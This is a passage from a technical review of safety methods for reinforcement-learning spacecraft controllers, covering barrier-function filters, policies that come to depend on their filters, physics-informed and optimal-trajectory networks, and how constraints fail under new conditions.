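2. The distance shrinks by $v$ each second, which lowers the limit. If $a$ is the rate at which the closing speed grows, then $\dot{h} = -c\,v - a$.
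3. The barrier condition becomes $a \le \alpha h - c\,v$.
4. With these numbers, $a \le 0.00054 - 0.00082 \approx -0.0003$ m/s².

The limit is negative, so the chaser must brake even though it is within the speed limit. If the policy commands 0.5 newtons towards the target, the filter replaces this with about 0.003 newtons away from it. If $\alpha$ were above about 0.15 per second, the chaser could coast.

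This calculation ignores orbital motion. The required braking is so small that the Clohessy–Wiltshire terms matter, and their effect depends on the chaser's position.

| Chaser's position | Orbital acceleration towards the target | Highest permitted thrust towards the target |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead or behind, along the orbit | 0 | −0.00028 m/s² |
| Above or below ($3n^2x$) | −0.00032 m/s² | +0.00003 m/s² |
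| To the side, out of the orbital plane ($-n^2z$) | +0.00011 m/s² | −0.00039 m/s² |

Directly above the target, orbital motion already slows the chaser by the required amount, so the thrust limit is about zero. A filter that left out the orbital term would brake unnecessarily there and too little to the side of the target.

If the policy let the same chaser coast, a switching filter would do nothing at first, because the speed would still be within the limit a second later. It would intervene only when the chaser was about to cross the limit, about six seconds later at 97 metres.

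### What the condition assumes

The guarantee that the margin stays positive holds only under several assumptions, and spacecraft put most of them under strain.

- **The command affects the margin's rate of change directly.** Thrust changes speed at once but distance only afterwards, so it does not appear in the first derivative of a distance limit. In the inspection task of Dunlap and colleagues, the battery and temperature limits need three derivatives before the torque appears. Engineers can rewrite such a limit, as with the braking distance, or apply the barrier condition repeatedly to a chain of derivatives.
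- **The gradient of $h$ is not zero at the edge of the safe set.** When the solar panels face away from the Sun, turning slightly produces no extra power, so the battery limit gives the filter no direction in which to turn. Dunlap and colleagues added a term for the Sun's angle to supply one.
- **The actuators are strong enough.** In every state of the safe set, some permitted command must satisfy the condition. At the docking speed limit 100 metres out, the chaser needs only about 1% of its thrust to brake. Limits on position are more demanding, and several constraints can also conflict with one another.
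- **The spacecraft starts inside the safe set.** From outside it, the condition pushes the margin back up, but the violation has already happened.
- **The model and the measured state are correct.** In the worked example, if the true speed is 0.405 m/s instead of 0.400, the chaser has to brake almost three times as hard.
- **The filter acts continuously.** Real filters act in steps. In ten seconds, full thrust changes the chaser's speed by 0.83 m/s, more than its entire speed limit. For this reason, the filter in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Multiagent Spacecraft Inspection* runs every second, although the policy decides only every ten.

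Controlling a formation also requires assuming what the other spacecraft will do. Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, compared one central filter for all the spacecraft with separate filters on each. In their random trials, the central filter never failed, but the separate filters sometimes did.

### Adding a filter to a finished policy

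*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint* measures what a filter adds to a policy that trained without one. A spacecraft must turn 80° to 180° without pointing its telescope into a forbidden cone. The policy first learned to turn with no cone present, then with one placed on its shortest path.

During the second phase, the reward function subtracted up to 10 points for every step inside the cone, and less for steps close to it. Each step within 0.25° of the target added about 10 points. Cutting through the cone for one second therefore lost roughly as many points as arriving one second earlier gained, which may explain why the policy sometimes did it.

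The barrier filter for this task works like a braking-distance calculation. It compares how far the telescope is from the cone with how fast it is approaching, assuming the spacecraft can brake at a rate $\mu$. A smaller $\mu$ means weaker assumed braking, so the filter intervenes earlier. The researchers ran 10,000 simulations of the same policy in each condition.

| | No filter | Filter, $\mu = 0.0025$ | Filter, $\mu = 0.0001$ |
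|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed into the cone | 2.66% | 0% | 0% |
| Did not settle on the target | 0.32% | 0.22% | 0.70% |
| Average time to settle | 27.8 s | 28.5 s | 37.2 s |
| Average reward | 7,282 | 7,233 | 6,373 |

The well-tuned filter removed every violation and delayed the average turn by less than a second. The overcautious filter also removed every violation, but it was slower and left more turns unfinished than no filter at all. The turns that remained unfinished with the well-tuned filter came from other faults in the policy, which a filter for one constraint does not repair. In those turns, the policy either stopped slightly off target or circled around a wrong direction.

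Finding no violations in 10,000 runs suggests a true violation rate below about 0.03%, but only for conditions like those in the test. The simulated spacecraft had the same moment of inertia as in training and experienced no disturbances. The filter includes margins for disturbances and for movement between its 0.1-second steps, but these were set very small for the test. The result also doesn't show how the filter behaves with weakened actuators.

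*Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) likewise reports that a filter kept an inspection controller safe even though the controller had been trained without regard to safety.

### Why a policy can come to depend on its filter

A filter that runs during training becomes part of the policy's training environment. Suppose a docking spacecraft is at its speed limit. One policy commands full thrust towards the target, and another commands exactly the gentle braking that the limit requires. A barrier filter turns both commands into the same thrust. Both policies reach the same next state and earn the same reward, so training does not favour the one that brakes.

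A policy is filter-dependent if it is safe or successful only while the filter it trained with is active. Hamilton and colleagues trained one group of docking agents with a barrier filter and no penalty for using it. In tests, the filter changed these agents' commands on about 88% of steps. The agents had learned to push towards the target and rely on the filter to control their speed. They docked in 96% of runs with the filter on, but with it off they flew too fast and docked in 23%.

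### Hamilton and colleagues' experiment

In 2022, Hamilton and colleagues tested for this systematically. They criticised earlier comparisons of safe training methods for giving the safe agents easier starting states, tuning only the new method and reporting a single training run. They trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, filter and training method. The ten agents for each combination differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training.

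The tasks were the pendulum and docking in two and three dimensions. The docking tasks used all four filters: switching or barrier, each with a formula or a forecast. The agents trained in five ways:

| Training method | Filter active | Penalty | Action recorded for learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | None | The policy's |
| Punished violations | No | For breaking a constraint | The policy's |
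| Filter only | Yes | None | The policy's |
| Punished interventions | Yes | When the filter acts | The policy's |
| Corrected action | Yes | None | The filter's |

After training, each agent flew 100 test runs with the filter and 100 without. For agents trained with PPO, the table gives the share of runs that ended in docking, first with the filter on and then with it off.

| Task and filter | Filter only | Punished interventions | Punished violations, no filter in training |
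|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, switching, formula | 85% / 83% | 88% / 89% | 67% / 68% |
| 2D, switching, forecast | 92% / 34% | 73% / 46% | 91% / 93% |
| 2D, barrier, formula | 96% / 23% | 93% / 80% | 68% / 69% |
| 2D, barrier, forecast | 96% / 19% | 95% / 77% | 78% / 76% |
| 3D, switching, formula | 60% / 55% | 94% / 93% | 90% / 89% |
| 3D, switching, forecast | 50% / 44% | 89% / 92% | 81% / 79% |
| 3D, barrier, formula | 68% / 54% | 89% / 89% | 88% / 89% |
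| 3D, barrier, forecast | 3% / 0% | 3% / 0% | 3% / 80% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on the filter, and that chance partly determines which ones do, since agents in the same group differed. In two dimensions, three of the four unpunished groups lost 58 to 77 percentage points when the filter was off. These drops compare the same agents with the filter on and off, so luck in training cannot explain them.

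Chance matters more when comparing one group with another. The agents in the last column all trained without a filter, so the four two-dimensional groups should have trained under the same conditions, but their success rates without a filter range from 68% to 93%. A difference of ten or twenty points between two kinds of filter may therefore be largely due to chance.

The last row probably reflects a faulty or badly tuned filter, so it isn't evidence of whether agents come to depend on a filter they trained with. This filter changed the command at every step, and it cut the success rate of agents that had trained without it from 80% to 3%.

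Hamilton and colleagues recommend training with the formula-based switching filter. They reason that the agent explores more on its own because this filter intervenes only at the last moment, whereas a barrier filter keeps steering the agent away from the limit.

Recording the filter's action instead of the policy's almost completely prevented PPO from docking. A rule in *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) explains this result. Algorithms such as PPO learn from actions that the current policy chose, so the policy's own command must be recorded. SAC can learn from another controller's actions, but in the docking study it succeeded in no more than about 11% of runs under any method. The rewards had been tuned for PPO, so these results are weak evidence of how filters affect SAC.

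### Why punishing interventions is not a cure

In theory, even a small penalty for each correction should prevent dependence. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtract an amount that grows with the size of the correction:

$$r' = r - \lambda\,\lVert u_{\text{policy}} - u_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2$$

If the policy had proposed $u_{\text{safe}}$ itself, the spacecraft would have moved the same way and the penalty would have been zero. So for any positive $\lambda$, a perfectly trained policy never proposes a command that the filter has to change.

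Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that, in practice, the penalty's weight affects the resulting policy and nothing guarantees that the policy's commands will always be safe. In Hamilton and colleagues' docking tasks, the penalty was 0.001 points per intervention, while docking earned 1 point. Agents trained with this penalty and the two-dimensional barrier filters still triggered about 200 interventions per run, for a total penalty of 0.2 points. Flying close to the speed limit brings the reward sooner, but random variation in the policy's commands during training then occasionally triggers the filter. Flying slowly enough to avoid this may reduce the total reward by more than the penalties would.

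Punishment helped a great deal in three dimensions, where punished agents trained with the forecasting switching filter docked in 89% of runs with the filter on and 92% with it off. In two dimensions, with the same kind of filter, punished agents succeeded less often than unpunished ones when the filter was on, and still succeeded in only 46% of runs when it was off. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of a larger penalty to future work.

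Even with a larger penalty, the policy would get no practice at recovering from unsafe states, because the filter keeps the spacecraft out of them throughout training. If the filter later fails, the spacecraft may enter a state that the policy never encountered in training, even if the policy rarely needed correction.

### What later studies add

Later work has mostly tested parts of this result. The shield studies described earlier, by Reed and colleagues and by Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub, agree with it for discrete actions.

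Other researchers accept that the controller depends on the filter because they intend to keep the filter on. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained controllers for a small drone with a filter that plans several steps ahead. Training with the filter reduced chattering, in which the controller repeatedly steers toward a limit and the filter repeatedly corrects it, compared with adding the filter only after training. It also prevented violations during training and let the controller learn from less experience.

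*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that if a filter prevents every violation and restricts the policy no more than necessary, training with the filter converges to the best performance that any safe policy can achieve. This result applies to the policy and filter together. The policy may still be unsafe without the filter, because an unsafe command that the filter corrects can earn the same reward during training as a safe one.

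Two robotics papers also treat the policy and filter as one controller. *FAITH* (2026) trains a policy through a learned filter without any safety term in the reward, and evaluates the two together. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the filter searches for a safe command near the policy's choice and switches to a backup if it finds none. The policy trains and operates with the same filter, so it learns to avoid needless corrections. Both rely on learned safety estimates, which are harder to certify than a formula derived from orbital mechanics.

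### How to test for dependence

Engineers can detect dependence by flying the same policy with and without its filter:

1. Train several policies with different random seeds and stop all learning before the test.
2. Fly each policy from the same starting states with the filter on and with it off.
3. In both conditions, record task success, the number of violations and the largest violation.
4. With the filter on, count the interventions and measure how much each one changes the command.
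5. Report each policy separately, because an average can combine dependent and independent ones.

Comparing success rates alone is not enough, as four of Hamilton and colleagues' PPO groups show:

| Agents | Docked, filter on / off | Steps with an intervention, filter on | Steps with a violation, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, switching by forecast, unpunished | 92% / 34% | 28% | 84% |
| 2D, switching by formula, unpunished | 85% / 83% | 69% | 67% |
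| 2D, barrier by formula, punished | 93% / 80% | 39% | 39% |
| 3D, switching by forecast, punished | 89% / 92% | Almost none | 0.2% |

The agents in the second row could dock without the filter, but they broke a speed limit on two thirds of their steps and slowed down only in time to dock. Measuring only docking would therefore miss that they still needed the filter to obey the speed limit.

Violations also need to be counted with the filter on. The same agents had an average return of −22.5 with the filter. Approaching and docking add about 2 points and each intervention subtracts 0.001, so most of the loss must come from the speed penalty, which is at least 0.1 points for each step above the limit. The chaser therefore seems to have flown slightly above the speed limit for more than 200 steps per run while the filter was active.

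In the last row, the filter almost never acted, so flights with and without it should have been nearly identical. Yet flights without it had about one violation per run. Either the filter missed these violations, or its interventions and the violations were counted using different tests. Recording violations both with and without the filter would show which explanation is right.

### Learning a less cautious barrier

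A barrier filter makes the smallest correction it can now, which can waste fuel when a slightly larger one would save thrust later. It can also reject states that are safe. *Learning Safety-Guaranteed, Non-Greedy Control Barrier Functions Using Reinforcement Learning* (Wijayatunga, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. It starts from an existing method that accounts for thrust limits and constructs a certified set, a smaller part of the safe set that the spacecraft can provably remain in.

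Inside the certified set, their policy chooses $\alpha$ from moment to moment, along with a second number that determines how strongly the spacecraft heads for its goal. A quadratic program then computes the thrust. The safety proof holds whatever value of $\alpha$ the policy picks, because $\alpha$ multiplies $h$, which is zero at the edge of the set, so the margin is not allowed to shrink there. Like the barrier condition itself, this argument assumes continuous control, but the docking simulation updates the thrust every half second.

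Outside the certified set, a second network adds a learned term to the barrier function:

$$h(s) = h_0(s) + \bar{h}_0\,h_{\text{RL}}(s)$$

Here $h_0$ is the original constraint and $\bar{h}_0$ is its average over the starting states. No proof covers this part. If the learned term is large enough, $h$ can be positive in a state that violates the original constraint, and the filter would then accept that state.

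In the docking test, a 1,000 kg chaser has to stay within 10° of the docking axis as it approaches a target that turns at 0.6° per second. The researchers simulated the approach from 100 starting states.

| Controller | Stayed safe | Median fuel use | Fuel use exceeded in 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed barrier | 88% | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Learned $\alpha$ | 88% | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Learned $\alpha$ and learned barrier | 95% | 0.64 | 1.00 |

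Learning $\alpha$ lowered median fuel use by 11%, and every run that had succeeded still did. Seven of the twelve runs that failed with the fixed barrier succeeded with the learned one, though some used a lot of fuel. The other five still failed, so the guarantee in the title applies to the certified set, not to every state that initially satisfies the constraint. For failed dockings, Wijayatunga and colleagues recommend aborting, holding position and replanning.

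They also report an 85% higher score on an inspection task, but this is weak evidence for the learned barrier. The fixed-barrier controller used preset burn times and applied no thrust to improve its view, while the learned-barrier controller chose both its burn times and the thrust it used for better viewing. The learned barrier also came into use in only three of 100 runs.

Its formula for that task also has a problem. It averages two margins, one for staying more than 15 metres from the target and one for staying within 1,200 metres:

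$$\frac{r^2 - 15^2}{1200^2 - 15^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1200^2 - r^2}{1200^2 - 15^2}$$

These always add up to 1, so their average is 0.5 at every distance $r$. The original constraints cancel out, and any effect of distance on the filter has to come entirely from the network.

The on–off test does not apply to this design because without the quadratic program there is no thrust command. Engineers can instead compare the learned values of $\alpha$ with a fixed value, and test the learned barrier separately on starting states outside the certified set.

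### Whether to train with the filter

Filters suit constraints on position, speed, pointing and power, where engineers have a good model of the motion and the actuators have spare force. Their benefits outweigh their drawbacks when a single violation could end the mission. They are much less suitable for contact with an object of unknown mass.

A policy can be trained without a filter and still use one in flight. Hamilton and colleagues found that agents trained in simulation without a filter and penalized for violations were consistently among the best. A sensible default is to train this way, add the filter afterwards, and test the policy and filter together. The attitude study followed this order, and its filter slowed the policy only slightly.

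Training with the filter makes sense when the policy learns on real hardware, or when a finished policy and its filter work against each other and chatter. The reward should then include a penalty for corrections, and PPO should learn from the policy's own commands. If the policy still fails the test with the filter off, the mission has to treat the filter as a part that must not fail and give it the necessary sensors, computing time and backup.

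## Building physical laws and optimality conditions into the network

Besides applying penalties, masks and filters from outside, designers can build a rule into the network itself. They can shape its output so that no command exceeds an actuator limit, train it to match the equations of motion, or train it on trajectories that use the least fuel or time. Only the output limit holds for every input. The other two methods depend on how well the network fits the equations or trajectories, and the fit can be poor where training data was sparse.

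### Outputs that cannot exceed a limit

The last layer of a network can produce a number $z$ of any size. To turn it into a thrust, a designer can pass it through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1:

$$u = \frac{u_{\max}}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The thrust now lies between 0 and $u_{\max}$ for any network weights and any sensor readings. For a torque that can act in both directions, $u_{\max}\tanh z$ likewise keeps the torque between $-u_{\max}$ and $u_{\max}$.

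When a limit applies to several commands together, the layer can project the output onto the feasible set, which means replacing it with the nearest permitted command. Suppose a swivelling thruster can deliver 1 newton in total and the network outputs (3, 4, 0) newtons. Clipping each axis separately gives (1, 1, 0), which changes the direction and still exceeds the limit, at 1.41 newtons. Projection gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), which is exactly 1 newton in the original direction. If the feasible set depends on the state, the projection becomes a small optimisation problem, like the one a barrier filter solves.

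Layers that bound the command can slow training. A sigmoid is nearly flat far from zero, so an output stuck near its limit changes very little with each update. Bounding the command also does not bound the spacecraft's state, so a chaser whose thrust never exceeds 1 newton can still collide with its target.

### Penalising departures from the equations of motion

A physics-informed neural network has a training loss that measures how badly its output breaks a known physical law. Goldman (2023), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Designing Spacecraft Trajectories*, used one to plan a flight from Earth's orbit to that of Mars. The spacecraft has a mass of 100 kg, an engine of up to 0.1 newtons and 1,000 days to arrive, and it should burn as little propellant as possible. Training works as follows:

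1. The network takes a time $t$ and produces raw numbers $N(t)$ for the position, velocity, mass and thrust.
2. An output layer bounds the thrust and fixes both ends of the path. With $z_0$ as the state at Earth and $z_f$ as the state at Mars, the path is
$$z(t) = e^{-a(t-t_0)} z_0 + \left[1 - e^{-a(t-t_0)} - e^{a(t-t_f)}\right] N(t) + e^{a(t-t_f)} z_f.$$
At the start only the first term matters, and at the end only the last.
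3. The program differentiates this path to find the rate of change $\dot z$ that it implies.
4. It compares $\dot z$ with the rate $f(z,u)$ that gravity and the thrust would produce, and averages the squared difference over 200 points in time.
5. It adds the propellant used, multiplied by a small weight, and adjusts the network to reduce the total.

The equations of motion are therefore a penalty with a fixed weight, and the network can trade a small violation for saved propellant.

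In one example, the trained network's planned trajectory used 19.84 kg of propellant, close to the theoretical minimum of 19.78 kg. When Goldman ran the planned thrust through a conventional simulator, the spacecraft missed Mars by 0.073 AU (about 11 million km) and its velocity was off by about 1.2 km/s. The network's own path ended exactly at Mars because the output layer forces it to. The 19.84 kg doesn't include the propellant needed to correct these errors.

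The network's structure guarantees that the thrust stays within 0.1 newtons and that the path joins Earth to Mars, even with random weights. But no spacecraft could fly an untrained network's path, because the network learns the physics only through training. Training does not always succeed. When Goldman left out an early check that restarts unpromising networks, 16 of 40 training runs crashed.

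This network is also a plan rather than a policy, because its only input is time. It would output the same commands after an engine failure as before.

### Training on optimal trajectories

Optimal control theory can define mission success as reaching the target with the least fuel or in the least time. Pontryagin's principle gives conditions that any such trajectory has to satisfy. It attaches a costate $\lambda$ to each state variable, which measures how much the remaining cost would change if that variable changed slightly. At every moment, the optimal command minimises the Hamiltonian,

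$$H = \text{running cost} + \lambda \cdot f(x, u),$$

where $f$ gives the rate of change of the state $x$. Origer and Izzo (2024), in *Closing the gap*, apply this to a landing on the asteroid Psyche that uses the least fuel. The thrust should point along $-\lambda_v/\lVert\lambda_v\rVert$, where $\lambda_v$ is the costate of the velocity. The throttle depends on the sign of

$$S = 1 - \frac{T_{\max}}{m}\lVert\lambda_v\rVert - \frac{T_{\max}}{I_{sp}\,g_0}\lambda_m.$$

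The 1 represents the penalty for burning propellant, the next term the benefit of the thrust, and the last the effect of the spacecraft being lighter afterwards. $I_{sp}g_0$ is the exhaust speed. The engine runs at full thrust when $S$ is negative and is off when $S$ is positive.

The principle also determines how the costates change over time, which leaves only their starting values unknown. A solver has to search for values that bring the spacecraft to its target. This search can take a long time or fail, so running it on board is risky.

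A guidance and control network avoids the search by learning the optimal command for each state in advance. *Optimality principles in spacecraft neural guidance and control* (Izzo, Blazquez and colleagues, 2024; preprint 2023) makes the case for these networks. Conventional spacecraft track a path that engineers planned on the ground. After a disturbance, returning to that path can waste fuel, because another route may now be better. The network instead gives the optimal command for the spacecraft's current state. *Real-Time Optimal Guidance and Control for Interplanetary Transfers Using Deep Networks* (2020) had already applied this idea to interplanetary flight.

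The network needs many examples of optimal flight. Origer and Izzo produced them by working backwards:

1. Solve the problem once, to get a single optimal trajectory.
2. Change the costates at its end slightly, keeping Pontryagin's conditions satisfied.
3. Integrate the equations backwards in time. The result is a trajectory that meets the same conditions and reaches the same target from a different starting point.
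4. Repeat this, and record the state and the command at 100 points along each trajectory.
5. Train the network to reproduce the command from the state.

Izzo and colleagues generated 400,000 trajectories this way for a transfer from the asteroid belt to an orbit nearer the Sun. They report that producing all of them takes about as much computation as solving the original problem once.

Small imitation errors add up over a 4.6-year flight. On one trajectory, the trained network left the spacecraft 1,241,662 km from its target at the planned arrival time. Origer and Izzo then differentiated the whole simulated flight with respect to the network's parameters and adjusted those parameters to reduce the final miss distance, which fell to 2,991 km. Across 500 trajectories, the average miss distance fell by 70%. For the landing, the average position error fell by 98%, but the velocity error fell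 by only 40%.

### Imitation compared with reinforcement learning

Holt, Origer and Izzo (2025), in *Comparing Behavioural Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Guidance and Control Networks*, trained small networks on four tasks by imitation (behavioural cloning) and by reinforcement learning (PPO). Without disturbances, the imitating network finished the asteroid-belt transfer 5 days later than the optimal solution, and the PPO network finished 15 days later. For the descent to Psyche, the masses in their results imply that the optimal solution burned 13.9 kg of propellant, the imitating network 14.6 kg and the PPO network 18.9 kg.

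They then ran 200 simulations for each kind of disturbance. The table gives the share that reached the target position and speed, first for imitation and then for PPO.

| Task | Different starting state | Missed thrust | Navigation errors | Thrust errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid-belt transfer, least time | 100% / 100% | 98.5% / 93% | 98% / 100% | 84.5% / 98.5% |
| Earth to Mars, least fuel | 4% / 100% | 2.5% / 93.5% | 7.5% / 100% | 0.5% / 87% |
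| Landing on Psyche, least fuel | 22% / 100% | 64.5% / 92.5% | 82% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Landing on comet 67P, least fuel | 100% / 100% | 19% / 96% | 0% / 74.5% | 100% / 100% |

PPO did better in most cases, partly because it trained with random starting states and random variation in the commands. The imitating network trained only on optimal flights, so a disturbance could take it outside its training data. Its result in the Mars row, however, mostly reflects a mismatch between its training examples, which all ended at one fixed point, and the task of reaching a moving planet. Even without disturbances, it arrived at 1,502 m/s, well above the 1,000 m/s limit.

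A network trained by imitation also reproduces the flaws in its examples. Pontryagin's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for optimality, so a trajectory can satisfy them and still be worse than a very different route. For a descent to comet 67P, for example, the solver found a trajectory with one and a half turns around the comet, while the PPO network found one with half a turn that used about a sixth less propellant.

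Izzo and colleagues prefer imitation where engineers can model the motion well and disturbances are small, as in much of deep space. They note that reinforcement learning copes better with uncertainty, but that it is often unclear what a hand-designed reward optimises.

### Bounds for a trained network

A low imitation error does not show how far the spacecraft can stray before the network fails. In *Certifying Guidance & Control Networks*, Origer, Izzo and colleagues (2024) address this by approximating the final state as a polynomial function of the errors in the starting state, and they estimate how large those errors can be before the approximation becomes unreliable.

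The test requires the spacecraft to pass 1 km above Psyche at no more than 15 m/s in at least 95% of cases, when its starting mass is uncertain by 5% either way. The calculation gives 98%. This is useful evidence, but it assumes that the final velocities follow a normal distribution. The error bounds come from a polynomial of limited order and cover one state variable at a time, so they do not rule out problems when position, speed and mass are all slightly wrong.

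### Predicting costates instead of thrust

The network can also predict the costates and leave a formula to compute the thrust. *Neural Costate Guidance for Autonomous Cislunar Low-Thrust Trajectory Generation* (Graebner and Beeson, 2026) uses this approach for flights from a high Earth orbit to orbits near the Moon. A single prediction is not accurate enough for these flights, so the software gets new costates from the network at regular intervals and refines them with a few correction steps.

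In the hardest tests of one transfer, with navigation errors and engine outages, the method brought 94% of the spacecraft to their orbit, compared with 72% and 51% for two standard controllers that track a planned path. It used about as much fuel as solving the whole problem again on board, with about a sixtieth of the computation. On a second transfer, to a less stable orbit, its success rates were lower, but it still beat the alternatives in the harder tests. Small early errors can grow until the network receives states unlike any in its training data.

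For a lunar landing under uniform gravity, the position costate is constant and the velocity costate changes linearly with time. *Optimality-Informed Neural Networks for Lunar Landing Trajectory Optimization* (2026) builds both facts and the formula for the optimal thrust into the network's architecture, so the network does not have to learn them.

| Network | True for any weights | Depends on training |
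|---|---|---|
| Goldman's transfer plan | Thrust limit; both ends of the predicted path | Whether a spacecraft can fly the path |
| Origer and Izzo's landing network | Throttle between 0 and 1 | Near-optimal commands; reaching the target |
| Graebner and Beeson's costate network | Thrust follows Pontryagin's formula for the predicted costates | Whether those costates are right |
| Lunar landing network | Costates vary over time as the theory requires under uniform gravity | The values that fix the particular trajectory |

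If the costates are wrong, the network computes a command that is optimal for a different problem. Nothing in the middle column therefore guarantees that the spacecraft arrives or avoids an obstacle.

### A learned correction with a Lyapunov test

A network can also be used only to correct a conventional controller. *MPC for underactuated spacecraft control with a Lyapunov supervised physics-informed neural network* (Ayanmanesh Motlaghmofrad, Cena and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a spacecraft that cannot produce torque about one axis. Every half second, the controller plans the wheel torques for the next 12 seconds. The controller's model of the spacecraft's inertia is slightly wrong, so the network estimates the torque that the model leaves out. In training, the program adds this estimate to the equations of rotation, simulates ten short steps and compares the predicted turning rate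 with the true one.

A supervisor decides how much of the correction to use. It relies on a Lyapunov function, a measure of error that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else:

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\omega^\top J\,\omega + k\,(1 - q_0)$$

Here $\omega$ is the turning rate, $J$ the inertia and $k$ a positive constant. For a pointing error of $\theta$, $q_0$ equals $\cos(\theta/2)$. If $V$ never increases, the spacecraft cannot drift away from its goal. At each update, the supervisor does the following:

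1. It takes the conventional torque $\tau_{\text{nom}}$ and the network's correction $\tau_{\text{corr}}$, which software caps at 0.015 newton-metres. The wheel motors can deliver 0.05.
2. It computes a pessimistic test torque, $\tau_{\text{test}} = \tau_{\text{nom}} - 2\alpha\,\tau_{\text{corr}}$, to cover the case where the network has the direction of the disturbance backwards and doubles it instead of cancelling it.
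3. It picks the largest $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for which $V$ would not increase under the test torque, and applies $\tau_{\text{nom}} + \alpha\,\tau_{\text{corr}}$.
4. If no positive $\alpha$ passes, or if the pointing error is below 1°, it drops the correction.

The minus sign in the printed test appears to be wrong. If a disturbance pushes in the same direction as the full correction, the total torque is $\tau_{\text{nom}} + 2\tau_{\text{corr}}$. Suppose the conventional torque lowers $V$ by 1 unit per second and the correction raises it by 2. The printed test gives $-1 - 4 = -5$ and allows the full correction, so $V$ rises by 1 unit per second. With a plus sign, the test would limit $\alpha$ to 0.25, and $V$ would keep falling. This may be only a misprint, but the stability claim depends on the sign.

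The researchers simulated 100 turns of 75° or 125°, each lasting 100 seconds, with three versions of the controller.

| Pointing error | Conventional | With network | With network and supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average after settling | 0.148° | 0.139° | 0.142° |
| Worst after settling | 0.494° | 0.339° | 0.375° |
| Average at the end | 0.087° | 0.072° | 0.076° |
| Worst at the end | 0.492° | 0.161° | 0.232° |

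The supervised network lowered the average error after settling by only 4%, but it cut the worst final error by 53%. Ayanmanesh Motlaghmofrad and colleagues report a 29% reduction in the variance of the final error, but their figures show that the standard deviation fell by 29%, which means the variance fell by about half.

All three versions met the 0.5° requirement, so the network added margin to a controller that already worked. The errors in the table come from periods when the pointing error was below 0.5°, but the supervisor switches the correction off below 1°. Any benefit in the supervised version must therefore come from a better approach to the target, not from holding position there. None of the simulations used a deliberately faulty network, so they did not test whether the supervisor stops a harmful correction.

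### When to build the rule in

A bounded output layer is worth using for almost any actuator limit, because it requires little computation and no training data. Physics-informed losses suit planning on the ground, where engineers can check the result in a conventional simulator before flight. They also suit small corrections to a controller that already works.

Training on optimal trajectories makes sense for long transfers and landings with well-known dynamics, where saving propellant is important and a solver can supply good examples. Reinforcement learning on simulated disturbances is safer where engines often misfire or navigation is poor, even if it uses more fuel. Holt and colleagues suggest training the network first to imitate optimal trajectories, then with reinforcement learning.

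None of these methods is enough to enforce a keep-out zone or a minimum battery charge. Optimal paths often run along the edge of what is allowed, so a network that imitates them imperfectly can enter the zone even if every example trajectory avoids it. Designers can plan the examples with extra clearance, but they should still put a filter between the network and the thrusters.

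## Why a constraint can fail in a new situation

Each method in the earlier sections enforces a constraint only under certain conditions. A budget on expected cost depends on the simulator's starting states and dynamics, a shield depends on its transition probabilities, and a safety filter depends on its model of how hard the spacecraft can brake. A new situation may violate one of these conditions but not the others.

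| What is new | Budget on expected cost | Mask or shield | Safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Lapses | Holds where a safe action remains | Holds inside the control-invariant set |
| Dynamics | Holds only for tiny changes | Fixed bans hold; predicted risks may be wrong | Holds up to its built-in margin |
| Sensor or actuator fault | Lapses | Holds if its inputs and predictions stay correct | Holds up to its built-in margin |
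| Task | Needs a new measurement after retraining | Holds, but may block the task | Holds, but may block the task |
| Hazard that no constraint mentions | No protection | No protection | No protection |

A limit built into the network's output layer holds in every row, but it restricts only the command. It can't prevent uncommanded thrust from a valve that sticks open.

### Unfamiliar starting states

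A budget limits an average over the starting distribution $\rho_0$, so it places no limit on what happens from a state that $\rho_0$ leaves out. If flight only changes how often the trained starting states occur, the damage is bounded. Suppose no starting state becomes more than $k$ times as likely as in training. Costs are never negative, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_{\text{new}}}[C] = \mathbb{E}_{\rho_0}\!\left[\frac{\rho_{\text{new}}(s_0)}{\rho_0(s_0)}\,C\right] \le k\,b.$$

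If fast approaches make up 1% of training episodes but 10% of real flights, a policy that met a budget of 0.1 violations per episode in training could average one violation per flight.

A barrier filter does not depend on how often a state occurred in training. Breeden and Panagou (2021) prove in *Robust Control Barrier Functions under High Relative Degree and Input Constraints* that a satellite starting anywhere in a certain inner part of the safe set stays safe as long as its commands meet their barrier condition. No filter can keep a spacecraft safe if it is outside the control-invariant set, as with the spacecraft that was too close to the wall to stop.

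Designers can widen $\rho_0$, which helps the policy. Before the policy takes control, the software can also check that the spacecraft is inside the set that the filter can protect. If it is outside, the previous controller can abort the approach while there is still room.

### Changed dynamics

Suppose the policy stays the same, but the true transition law $P'$ differs from the simulator's law $P$. For every state and action, let the total variation distance between the two laws, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event, be at most $\varepsilon$. Let $V(s)$ and $V'(s)$ be the expected discounted costs from state $s$ under $P$ and $P'$, and let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between them in any state.

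1. The cost of the current step is the same under both laws, so any difference comes from what follows:
$$V'(s) - V(s) = \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{P'}[V'] - \mathbb{E}_{P}[V]\big)$$
2. Adding and subtracting $\mathbb{E}_{P'}[V]$ splits this into two parts:
$$V'(s) - V(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P'}[V' - V] + \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{P'}[V] - \mathbb{E}_{P}[V]\big)$$
3. The first part is at most $\gamma\Delta$.
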